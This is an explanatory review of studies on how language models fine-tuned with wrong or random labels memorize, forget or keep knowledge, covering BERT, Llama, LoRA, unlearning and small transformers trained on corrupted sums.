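| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
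|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Expected if the noise carried over | 94 | 76 | 68 | 59 |

Only Qwen2 at 40% noise comes near the accuracy expected of a model that reproduces the noise. At 20% and 30%, it scored about 14 points above that level, so its result at 40% may have another cause, possibly a loss of confidence. A model that learned the ideal probabilities would give the true answer 80% at a noise rate of 20%, and 60% at a noise rate of 40%. The true answer's logit would then lead the other's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at 20% noise, but only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at 40%. Under greedy decoding, any error that favors the wrong answer by more than this lead reverses the model's choice. Accuracy can therefore collapse near 40% even if the model has stored none of the wrong labels.

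Qwen2 also had the fewest updates in which to memorize the labels. It trained in batches of 80 reviews, so three epochs took 375 updates, compared with about 940 for GPT-2 and 1,875 for Llama-2. Testing the models on the flipped training reviews could help separate the two explanations. A model that had memorized those reviews would reproduce nearly all of their wrong labels, while one that favored neither label would match only about half.

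The Llama-2 results are irregular. The model did slightly better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, but the one-point difference is within sampling error for 1,000 reviews. The researchers repeated the 40% run with three other random seeds, which gave 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels, so neither guessing nor reproducing the training error rate explains it. The model may have reversed its answers or output something other than the two labels, which also counts as wrong. Because results vary so much between seeds, a single run at 40% is weak evidence about Llama-2.

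The table may overstate how much random label flips, the kind the 59% prediction applies to, reduce GPT-2's accuracy. The table's 75.5% matches the accuracy that the paper's appendix gives for flips selected by their influence on the model. With randomly selected flips, GPT-2's accuracy was 82.3%.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on translation after replacing some reference sentences with unrelated ones. Llama-2 trained for ten epochs, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4 at 40% noise. If the model had produced unrelated sentences as often as it saw them in training, the score would have dropped by roughly 40%. In question answering, Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise but only to 73.9 at 40%, another sign of instability between runs.

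### What happens when training continues

Earlier experiments on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier, suggest that three epochs may be too short for wrong labels to take hold. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned it to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They scrambled up to half of the labels and observed three phases:

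- **Fitting:** Performance rises quickly on both training and new text as the model learns common patterns.
- **Settling:** Performance hardly changes for several epochs. The model gives mislabeled words their true labels and so disagrees with the training data.
- **Memorization:** The model begins to reproduce the wrong labels, and performance on new text falls.

In the settling phase, 30% label noise reduced performance on new text by only 0.9%. BERT learned almost no new examples in the third and fourth epochs, and most of the memorization came later. The settling phase was shorter with more noise. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two related models, went through the same phases.

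Arpit and colleagues had already seen image classifiers learn simple patterns before noise, but the long pause between the two was new. The pause did not occur when Tänzer and colleagues trained the BERT architecture from random weights, or in an image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR10, which began to memorize at once. Pretraining on text therefore appears to matter, though the comparison includes only one image network. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums with some wrong answers likewise gave the right answers to those sums first and memorized the wrong ones later.

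Early in training, BERT's resistance to noise also keeps it from learning patterns that are correct but rare. It needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 to do so with reasonable accuracy.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, measured how much memorization reduces accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on 21,246 IMDB film reviews with some labels flipped. In one set of runs, they kept the version that did best on a validation set, and in another they trained until the loss stopped falling. The next table compares the accuracies of both sets of runs on correctly labeled reviews with two calculations. One assumes that each new review gets the label of one similar training review, and the other assumes that it gets the majority label among five. Both calculations include BERT's ordinary error rate of 6%.

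| Labels flipped | Stopped early | Trained to convergence | Copying one neighbor | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.1 | 86.3 | 76.4 | 88.9 |
| 40% | 85.9 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 45% | 80.1 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 58.2 |

After full training, much of the label noise carried over to new inputs, but less than if the model had copied the label of the single most similar training example. The results are closer to what a vote among the five most similar examples would give. This comparison is only an analogy, but it is consistent with a model that stores wrong labels while still combining evidence from similar texts.

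Results with more than two classes support this reading. Zhu and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in AG News, a collection of news items on four topics. After full training, BERT scored 84.5% when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three topics, and 76.1% when all the wrong labels for a topic went to one other topic. Copying the label of the single nearest training example would give a little under 60% in both cases. In a vote, wrong labels do less harm if they are divided among several classes, because the correct class keeps a larger lead.

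Early stopping does not require a clean validation set. Zhu and colleagues used a validation set with the same noise as the training data, and at moderate noise rates the resulting accuracy was usually within half a percentage point of what a clean set would have given. If there are two classes and a fraction r of the labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of r + a(1 − 2r). This rises with a as long as r is below 50%, so the model that scores best on noisy labels is usually the best on clean ones too.

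### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable change to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the change is

Δw = B × A,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, a rank of 8 leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. With fewer numbers to adjust, a model might find it harder to memorize individual mistakes. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, cite a 2024 study by Kim, Kim and Lee that found such an effect, though the limited capacity also made it harder to learn from correct labels.

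The GPT-2 experiments do not show a benefit from LoRA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that, with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. However, if three epochs were too few for much memorization under either method, this comparison would not reveal a difference between them.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 97.0% with correct labels to 86.4% with 20% flipped and 64.6% with 40% flipped. BERT scored almost the same on IMDB after full fine-tuning, with 86.3% and 65.1% at those noise levels, so using a LoRA adapter does not by itself keep the noise from carrying over. Llama's accuracy dropped much less on tasks with more classes, as BERT's did. At 40% random noise, it fell from 98.6% to 90.2% on TREC,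 which has six types of question, and from 96.2% to 88.4% on AG News.

Limited capacity cannot explain much of the protection that adapters offer on datasets this small. The SST-2 training set has 5,099 sentences. Recording which 40% of them have flipped labels takes about 5,000 bits, and the adapter had 13.7 million trainable parameters. A low rank may still slow memorization, and if so, its benefit would depend on how long training lasts. Yuan and colleagues found that an ordinary adapter followed the usual order, fitting correctly labeled examples first and mislabeled ones gradually afterward.

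### Which layers change

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also used centered kernel alignment to compare the internal activations of models trained on clean and noisy labels. This measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. The score is 1 if their activations differ only by rotation and scaling. Clean-label models that differed only in their random seed scored at least 0.89 against each other. In the cases compared, noisy-label models scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean-label ones, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the lower scores.

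The largest changes were generally in the later layers, where linear probes also predicted sentiment best. The attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, changed little. Activations shifted even for reviews whose predicted label stayed the same. In Qwen2's last layer at 40% flips, the similarity score was 0.61 for those reviews and 0.26 for reviews whose prediction changed.

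Changes in late layers could reflect either stored labels or lower confidence in the true answer, so probes for the flipped labels are more direct evidence. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained probes on each layer of several language models to predict either the original or the flipped label of a mislabeled example. In some tasks, including SST-2 and TREC, the original label was easier to predict from earlier layers and the flipped label from later ones. The layer where this switch occurred varied widely across tasks, so no fixed part of the network appears to store the memorized labels.

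### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Unlike random flips, many real labeling mistakes depend on the input. Zhu and colleagues studied news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá that a program had labeled using keyword lists. For instance, the program assigned the topic "Africa" to headlines that named an African country or capital. About 50% of the Hausa labels and 33% of the Yorùbá labels were wrong.

A multilingual version of BERT scored 83.6% on Hausa when trained on human labels. With keyword labels it scored 47.0%, whether training stopped early or ran to convergence. On Yorùbá, accuracy fell from 74.5% with human labels to 64.7% with keyword labels. But BERT still reached 85.5% on AG News with 70% of the labels replaced at random, as long as training stopped early. The AG News training set is about fifty times larger than the Hausa one, which accounts for some of the difference.

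The training losses point to another reason. With random flips, BERT's loss was much higher on mislabeled examples than on correctly labeled ones when training stopped, so the two were easy to tell apart. With keyword labels, the losses overlapped much more, and BERT learned correct and incorrect labels at similar speeds. A keyword list is a simple rule that applies to new headlines, so a model can learn it in the fitting phase without memorizing any example.

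Larger models have the same weakness. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.8% on Hausa, where 49.6% of the training labels were correct, and 67.0% on Yorùbá, where 66.7% were correct. Here the error rate carried over nearly in full, probably because the model learned the rule that had produced the errors.

Models may also learn the labeling errors that people make. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated mistakes in labels for names in text. With simulated noise, the models at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the noisy ones they trained on. With real noise, they fitted the noisy labels from the start, so stopping training early would not have avoided the mistakes.

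Sometimes, though, label errors that depend on the input do only slightly more damage than random ones. Yuan and colleagues also gave SST-2 sentences wrong labels taken from a weaker classifier's mistakes. Llama-3.1 scored 83.9% at 20% noise and 63.2% at 40%, one to three points below its results with random flips. The harm probably depends on how easily a model can learn the pattern in the errors. If annotators of safety data tended to mark any request that mentions a weapon as unsafe, a model could learn that habit in its first epoch, and early stopping would not remove it.

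## Llama 2 fine-tuned on random answers to 21 tasks

A pretrained language model can already answer many of the questions in these tasks correctly. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* is the most direct test of what happens to this ability when the model is trained on random labels. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on random answers to questions from 21 tasks. Its answers to the training questions became almost random. On new questions, it answered randomly in some tasks and remained accurate in others.

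The study tested three old models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and GPT-J and GPT-2 date from 2021 and 2019.

### Random labels as an unlearning method

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability or a piece of knowledge from a trained model. Retraining from scratch without the relevant data is usually too expensive, so they look for ways to "unlearn" it by fine-tuning. One common way is to train on random labels. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives a typical form of the loss:

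loss = average loss on the forget set + λ × average loss on the retain set

The forget set contains the examples to unlearn, each with a label drawn at random from the wrong answers. The retain set contains other examples with correct labels, and λ determines their weight.

This method always flips the label on a two-choice question, because there is only one wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the label at random, so it was correct half of the time, and they used no retain set. A model can fit flipped labels by working out the right answer and giving the other one, but working out the right answer doesn't help it fit random labels.

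### The two stages of training

The researchers turned every task into two-choice questions by keeping the true answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The tasks covered science, commonsense, reading comprehension, mathematics, toxicity and language understanding. Several were entailment tasks, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Most tasks had up to 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and the researchers removed test questions that also appeared in the training set. They counted the answer with the higher average token probability as the model's choice.

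The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 on correct answers and kept the version that did best on a validation set. Then they fine-tuned that version on random answers, flipping a new coin for every question in every epoch. They continued for 100 epochs or until test accuracy fell below 50%.

The learning rate for the random answers was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate for the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that forgetting would take several epochs, because a high enough learning rate can make a model forget anything. The results therefore show which abilities survive training at this moderate rate, and a higher rate might have removed more of them. The runs were still long, at about 33,000 updates (100 epochs on 1,000 questions, in batches of three), compared with fewer than 2,000 in the experiments that trained Llama-2 and two smaller models on flipped sentiment labels.

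### Forget gap and forget ratio

Zhang and colleagues measure forgetting in two ways. The forget gap is the accuracy that remains above chance:

forget gap = accuracy after random answers − 0.5

On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model still answered 86% of new questions correctly. Its forget gap was 0.36, where 0 would mean complete forgetting.

The forget ratio compares the accuracy lost with the most that the model could have lost:

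forget ratio = (accuracy after correct answers − accuracy after random answers) / (accuracy after correct answers − 0.5)

Suppose a model scores 55% after training on random answers. If it had scored 95% before the training, the forget ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so it has forgotten most of the task. If it had scored only 56%, the ratio is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. The forget gap is 0.05 in both cases.

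### Which tasks the model forgot

The table gives percent accuracy on new questions after training on random answers, for the 19 tasks listed in the paper's appendix. The researchers ran the experiment with up to 1,000 training questions and again with 100.

| Task | What it tests | 1,000 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Entailment that depends on a pronoun | 97 | 97 |
| ARC Easy | School science | 86 | 84 |
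| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 80 | 77 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 79 | 61 |
| CREAK | Commonsense claims, true or false | 77 | 71 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic statements | 77 | 80 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 76 | 84 |
| PIQA | Physical commonsense | 69 | 71 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 66 | 63 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 63 | 73 |
| MathQA | Mathematical word problems | 56 | 52 |
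| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 50 | 66 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 50 | 77 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 59 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 50 | 71 |
| RTE | Entailment | 50 | 57 |
| CB | Entailment | 50 | 61 |
| COPA | Causes and effects | 50 | 51 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning twice | 50 | 62 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that forgetting carries over to new questions in entailment tasks but not in science and commonsense tasks. The table supports this only as a tendency. Accuracy fell to chance on RTE and CB, but not on MultiNLI and WNLI, which also test entailment. It also fell to chance on ARC Challenge and COPA, which test science and commonsense. On some tasks, accuracy fell but stayed above its level before any fine-tuning, so the random answers did not fully undo what the model had just learned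 from the correct ones.

The stopping rule makes the scores of 50% hard to interpret. Training ended the first time test accuracy dropped below 50%. A model with a true accuracy of 52% has about a one in ten chance of scoring below 50% on a test of 1,000 questions, and a long run includes many such tests. The rule therefore exaggerates how completely and stably the model forgot these tasks. It does not weaken the findings for ARC Easy or PIQA, where accuracy stayed well above chance for all 100 epochs.

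With 100 training questions, no task ended at 50%, and RTE was still at 57%. Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting similar with 100 and 1,000 questions. The averages are close, at 69% and 65%, but the results for BoolQ and QNLI each differ by more than 20 points between the two sizes. The 100-question runs also had about a tenth as many updates, so the gaps may come from less training rather than fewer questions.

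### Flipped labels and other models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with flipped labels. A model that learned to give the wrong answer every time would turn an accuracy of 90% into 10%, so they changed the forget ratio's denominator to

accuracy after correct answers − (1 − accuracy after correct answers).

For example, if accuracy fell from 90% to 86%, the ratio would be 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. Flipped labels also had little effect on the tasks that random labels had barely affected.

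Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule. The model did not apply that rule to new questions in the resistant tasks, so the randomness of the labels cannot fully explain why forgetting failed to spread. With flipped labels, the model could also have memorized the wrong answers to the training questions and kept answering new ones as before.

GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and the much smaller GPT-2 were less accurate than Llama 2 after training on correct answers, but they resisted forgetting on broadly the same tasks. The pattern is therefore not specific to Llama 2 or to one model size. It is still unknown whether it holds for much larger models or for models with extensive instruction and safety training.

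### Effects on other tasks

The researchers also trained the model on random answers to one task and tested it on another. How much the model forgot depended mainly on the test task, and much less on the training task. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered new science questions accurately but gave random answers to entailment questions. On many tasks, the model forgot more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task. Training on random answers to commonsense questions caused the most forgetting on other tasks, although the model's commonsense answers were themselves among the hardest to change.

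These results are hard to explain if the model learns, task by task, that certain questions have no reliable answer, because it would then have become uncertain about science, and its performance on entailment would not have changed. Some abilities may instead be fragile, so that many different changes to the weights disrupt them.

The paper does not specify whether the model had first trained on correct answers to the test task. If it had not, a low entailment score might also partly reflect how poorly the original model did on that task.

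### What predicts forgetting

A task's difficulty did not predict how well the model would forget it, but two other properties did to some extent, at least across tasks.

The model tended to forget tasks on which it had been less confident, with confidence measured as the probability of the true answer relative to the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues call confidence weakly predictive in their abstract, partially predictive in their results, and not predictive in their conclusion, so the relationship is probably weak.

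The arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect only a modest effect. Let q be the probability of the true answer and z = ln(q/(1 − q)) the difference between the two answers' logits. With coin-flip labels, training lowers z on average at a rate proportional to q − 0.5. If each question had its own adjustable z, the time to fall from z₀ to z₁ would be proportional to

ln( sinh(z₀/2) / sinh(z₁/2) ).

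A question that starts at 99% would then take about 1.4 times as long to reach 60% as one that starts at 95%, and a question that starts at 99.9% would take 1.9 times as long. High initial confidence can therefore delay forgetting on a training question, but a delay of this size does not explain why accuracy on new ARC Easy questions was still 86% at the end. The change on the training questions must not have spread to the new ones.

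The other predictor was how much the model's activations varied from question to question. The researchers measured this at the last token of each question by adding up the variance of every activation dimension, which equals the trace of the covariance matrix. Tasks with a smaller total were easier to forget, likely because when the model represents a task's questions similarly, an update for one question also affects the others. This measure requires no labels, so a developer could calculate it before trying to unlearn a task.

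Neither property predicted which questions within a task the model would forget. The order in which the model learned the questions was a slightly better predictor. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on correct answers after the forgetting stage and recorded when the probability of each true answer rose above 60%. The questions it learned first tended to be those it had forgotten last, but the correlation was modest.

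### The answers remain in the activations

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the abilities were gone by training linear probes on the model's activations five layers from the end. Each probe used the activations for a question and an answer to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The probes did about as well after the model was fine-tuned on random answers as before, even for tasks on which the model now answered at random. They call this shallow forgetting, because the activations still contained the information needed to answer correctly.

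The probes trained on correct answers and often had more inputs than there were questions, so they could have learned part of the task themselves. The researchers limited this with regularization and early stopping, and tested the probes on new questions. They did not report a control task with random outputs, the check that Hewitt and Liang proposed, so it is unclear how much of the probes' accuracy comes from the model's activations. Comparing the probes' accuracy before and after fine-tuning is still useful, since a large loss of information should have made them less accurate.

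### Did the model become indifferent?

*MEOW* (2024) also uses the idea that conflicting answers make a model uncertain, in this case for unlearning. It fine-tunes a model on several invented facts that contradict the one to unlearn. Its stated rationale is that the model, like a person with information overload, becomes "hesitant" and discards its original belief. The results for Llama 2 partly fit this idea.

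The loss favors near-random answers on the training questions. The model also can't simply memorize each question's label, because the labels are redrawn every epoch.

However, it does not rule out a different kind of memorization. Each question had the same two possible answers throughout training, and each answer was the label in about half of the epochs. The model could have learned, separately for each training question, to give those two answers equal probability. It would then show no preference between them on the training questions but answer new questions as accurately as before, which is roughly what happened on ARC Easy. In the resistant tasks, the model remained accurate even on questions very similar to the training questions, which also suggests that it had learned something specific to the training questions. Similarly, *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that several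 other unlearning methods worked less well on rephrased versions of the questions they targeted.

For tasks such as RTE, the change did extend to new questions, but the experiment cannot distinguish indifference from a new output prior. A coin flip between the true and the wrong answer makes "yes" and "no" equally common labels, even if most of the true answers are "yes". Unbalanced labels, such as 70% "yes" regardless of the question, could have distinguished the two explanations.

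A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on a balanced test, so an accuracy of 50% does not prove that a model assigns equal probability to both answers. The probabilities on new questions would help distinguish the two cases, but the accuracy table does not include them.

Indifference therefore reasonably describes the model's answers to training questions, and possibly its answers to new questions in the tasks it forgot. It does not describe the model's answers in the resistant tasks, or its activations, since probes could still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

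### Wrong answers and Llama 3

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a related test, run mainly on the somewhat newer Llama 3 8B. One of its methods, Random Incorrect Answer, turns every wrong option of a multiple-choice question into a sentence and trains the model on all of them. A question with four options gives three sentences that contradict one another. Unlike coin-flip labels, these sentences never include the correct answer, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of one third to each wrong answer and zero to the correct one.

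Deeb and Roger tested whether the facts were gone by retraining the model on some of them and asking about the rest. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If retraining on 628 facts restores accuracy on 157 others, the model must still have contained those others. The researchers measured this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

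In runs that largely preserved the model's other abilities, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method tested. Training on wrong answers lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, even before the retraining. These results agree with the probe results for Llama 2 and are stronger evidence in one respect, because the model itself gave the recovered answers.

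Facts that the model had learned only recently were harder to recover. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on invented birthdays and then trained it on wrong ones. The recovery rate was below 35%, which suggests that little knowledge remained, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Contradictory answers can therefore remove recently fine-tuned knowledge much more thoroughly than pretrained knowledge, though the researchers tested this on only one dataset.

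### Random symbols in the prompt

Random labels can also affect how a model uses examples in its prompt. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts that contained several labeled examples, but replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Within a prompt, each symbol always stood for the same label, so the model had to work out the task from the examples. On eleven new tasks with instructions but no meaningful labels, symbol tuning raised the average accuracy of the 62-billion-parameter model from 57.0% to 71.4%.

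As a check, the researchers gave every example its own random symbol, so the examples no longer gave any information about the answer. The best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over the roughly 30,000 possible symbols, which gives a loss of about 10.3 nats on the choice of symbol. Using the examples can't lower that loss.

On new tasks without meaningful labels, models trained on random symbols did no better than models without symbol tuning, and sometimes did worse. They also did worse on tasks with meaningful labels. The models may have learned to ignore the examples in a prompt, or the training may have harmed them more generally.

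The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was a partial exception because random symbols harmed it less than consistent ones did on tasks with meaningful labels. Consistent symbols lowered its accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% when the prompt included instructions, perhaps because the model had learned to treat even meaningful labels as arbitrary.

### Mislabeled product reviews

Training can change a model in ways that depend little on whether the labels are correct. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on Amazon reviews. They trained one model on correct star ratings and another on deliberately wrong ones, then tested both on product reviews from the online store Flipkart, IMDB film reviews and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

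| Training data | Flipkart | IMDB | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.55 | 51.45 | 9.78 |
| Amazon reviews, correct labels | 15.85 | 48.65 | 3.34 |
| Amazon reviews, wrong labels | 16.75 | 48.80 | 4.02 |

The model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the one trained on correct labels on all three tests, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Both models did worse than the original on every test. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a model can learn useful structure from data even if the labels are wrong, but these results do not show any benefit. A more cautious reading is that training on wrong labels did about as much harm as training on correct ones.

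Another reason for caution is that a model elsewhere in the paper, also trained on correctly labeled Amazon reviews, scored 39.95% on Flipkart, 69.05% on IMDB and 12.97% on GSM8K. The paper does not explain why these figures are so much higher. It also does not report how well the model with wrong labels did on Amazon reviews, so we cannot tell whether it had learned the wrong ratings.

A different experiment in the same paper suggests that label frequencies can affect other tasks. About 81% of the original Flipkart reviews were positive, and a model trained on them scored 77.15% on IMDB film reviews. When the researchers raised the share of negative Flipkart reviews to half, IMDB accuracy fell to 57.80% and the model called more film reviews negative, as expected if training had changed its output prior. But the model trained on mostly positive reviews also called too many film reviews negative,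 which label frequencies alone cannot explain. Krishna and colleagues suspect that review length contributed, since negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer and the models may have learned to associate length with a negative rating.

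## How small transformers store wrong sums, and how much a model can store

Training on random answers made Llama 2 answer some tasks at random, yet probes could still read the correct answers from its activations. It is hard to trace how right and wrong answers coexist in a network that large. *Reason to Rote* studies the question in much smaller transformers, on two tasks with known solutions. Other researchers have measured how many bits a model can store, which helps show when a model lacks the capacity to memorize its labels.

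### Two tasks with some wrong answers

The first task is to add two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. The training set had 40,000 sums, and the researchers replaced 5% of the answers with random numbers. For example, 3012+2473 was given as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a false answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true one, so correct addition could not produce any part of it.

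The second task combines two facts. For example, the training text states that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The question is "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model that has never seen this question must first find Drew, whom the researchers call the bridge entity, and then Helen. The researchers replaced the answers to 320 of the 6,400 training questions with random names.

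Both models started from random weights. The model for sums had four layers and about 3 million parameters, and the model for questions had eight layers. The wrong labels stayed the same throughout training, which lasted about 600 epochs for the sums and 400 for the questions. After training, the models reproduced nearly all of their training labels, including the false ones, and answered nearly all new examples correctly. If they had made errors on new examples at the same rate as the training labels, about 5% of those answers would have been wrong.

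### The true sum first, then the false one

During training, the researchers tracked how often the model gave the false label on the mislabeled sums and how often it gave the true one, which it had never seen for those numbers. They scored only the first digit of each answer.

By step 4,000, or about 200 epochs, the model gave the true first digit on nearly 100% of the mislabeled sums. For example, it began its answer to 3012+2473 with a 5, although it had seen the label 7143 about 200 times. After step 5,000 this accuracy fell, and the model started to reproduce the false answers. The pattern was the same for the questions about people, except that accuracy on the true names never reached 100% for mislabeled questions.

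The first digit largely determines the rest of the answer. When the researchers gave the fully trained model the correct first digit, it completed almost all of the mislabeled sums correctly. In the example, it would complete "3012+2473=5" with 485. The model could therefore still add these numbers after memorizing a false answer for them.

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a simplified explanation of this order for low-rank adapters. Correct examples push the weights in shared directions, so their effects add up, while random wrong labels push in scattered directions. Memorization becomes noticeable after a time that is proportional to

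ln(1/η) / (learning rate × strength of the weakest shared pattern),

where η is the noise rate. With everything else equal, memorization would start about three times later at 5% noise than at 40%, since ln(1/0.05) is 3.0 and ln(1/0.4) is 0.92. The derivation assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. It agrees with the shorter settling phase that Tänzer and colleagues saw in BERT when they added more noise.

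### Both answers inside the network

*Reason to Rote* considers two ways the model could produce a memorized answer. The model could skip the addition on mislabeled sums, or it could compute the true sum every time and override it when it has stored a different answer.

The researchers tested this with the logit lens. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, and the last step turns this vector into logits. The logit lens applies that last step to the vector at an intermediate layer, to show which token the model would output if it stopped there. It has no parameters to train, whereas a linear probe could learn part of the task on its own. For example, a probe that memorized every pair of leading digits would predict half of the first digits correctly.

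At layer 2, the third of the four layers, the lens found the true first digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the false one for about 10%. At layer 3, the last, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model had computed many of the true sums before it replaced them with the false ones. The researchers saw the same sequence in the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B after resetting its weights and training it on the sums.

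Linear probes at layer 5 recovered the true name for more than 30% of the mislabeled questions about people, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 names.

### Memorized answers that depend on the rule

A model can contain the true answer without using it, so the researchers looked for the circuit behind each behavior, the smallest set of connections between the model's components that reproduces the behavior almost completely. For the questions, most of the circuit that answered new examples correctly was also part of the circuit that produced memorized wrong answers. The overlap suggests a common mechanism, but the same components could also do two unrelated jobs.

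A more direct test removed the bridge entity from the model's activations. If the model had simply attached a wrong name to the question about Adam, removing Drew should not affect its answer. The researchers trained linear probes to find the bridge entity in the activations, erased the directions the probes used, and repeated this until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. They then let the model continue from the altered activations. The probability of the memorized wrong name dropped substantially, especially when they altered layer 2. The drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions, so the memorized answers depended only partly on the bridge entity.

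Individual neurons in the addition model show how a memory can build on a rule. One memorized example was 3536+4028=6108, though the true sum is 7564. The most influential neuron for this example normally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorization, it still followed this pattern for most inputs, but its activation on this example had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the model output the wrong answer. The researchers call such small, local exceptions to a neuron's usual pattern "outlier heuristics".

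Putting activations from an early checkpoint, saved before memorization, into the higher layers of the final model sharply reduced its recall of the false answers but barely affected its answers to new sums.

### Lookup table or distributed encoding

*Reason to Rote* concludes that the model stores wrong labels in a distributed encoding rather than a lookup table. The paper defines a lookup table as storage in which certain tokens or intermediate results form a key, and the model can't retrieve the label if any part of the key is missing. In a distributed encoding, each part of the input contributes some evidence for the label, so the model can often recall it even when some parts are missing.

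To compare the two, the researchers disabled important attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In the questions about people, disabling the heads that read the first person or either relation greatly weakened correct answers to new questions but weakened memorized answers less. In the sums, disabling the heads that read the leading digits weakened addition more than memory. Disabling those that read the second digits weakened memory by a similar amount but hardly affected addition. The stored answers therefore depended on several digits, including some that matter little for the first digit of the true sum.

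These results are stronger evidence against a strict lookup table than against lookup in general. A nearest-neighbor system also tolerates a damaged query, as long as the right entry remains the closest match. The model still behaves as a per-example memory, since it answers 7143 for one particular pair of numbers, with no rule connecting that answer to the input, and gets other sums right. "Distributed" describes how the network stores the exception.

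The models were tiny, and only a small share of their labels was wrong. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave results similar to those at 5%, but the researchers expect accuracy on new examples to collapse eventually as noise increases. They also trained the models from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge of arithmetic. A pretrained model that already knows the rule might store exceptions differently.

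### When wrong labels come first

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) note in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* that image classifiers also tend to learn the common pattern before the corrupted labels. But the two-layer networks that Liu and Lu (2026) trained in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones early in training. Their task was addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112. Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can produce a larger adjustment per example when every update uses the whole training set, as theirs did. *Reason to Rote* used batches of about a twentieth of its sums, which may partly explain the different order.

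Even so, the networks learned the rule. When a network learns modular addition, its weights rise and fall in waves as the input number increases. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and discarded the rest. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly, while the full network did poorly. The discarded part mainly reproduced the wrong labels. Selecting whole neurons instead of filtering their weights improved accuracy much less, which suggests that the rule and the exceptions shared many neurons.

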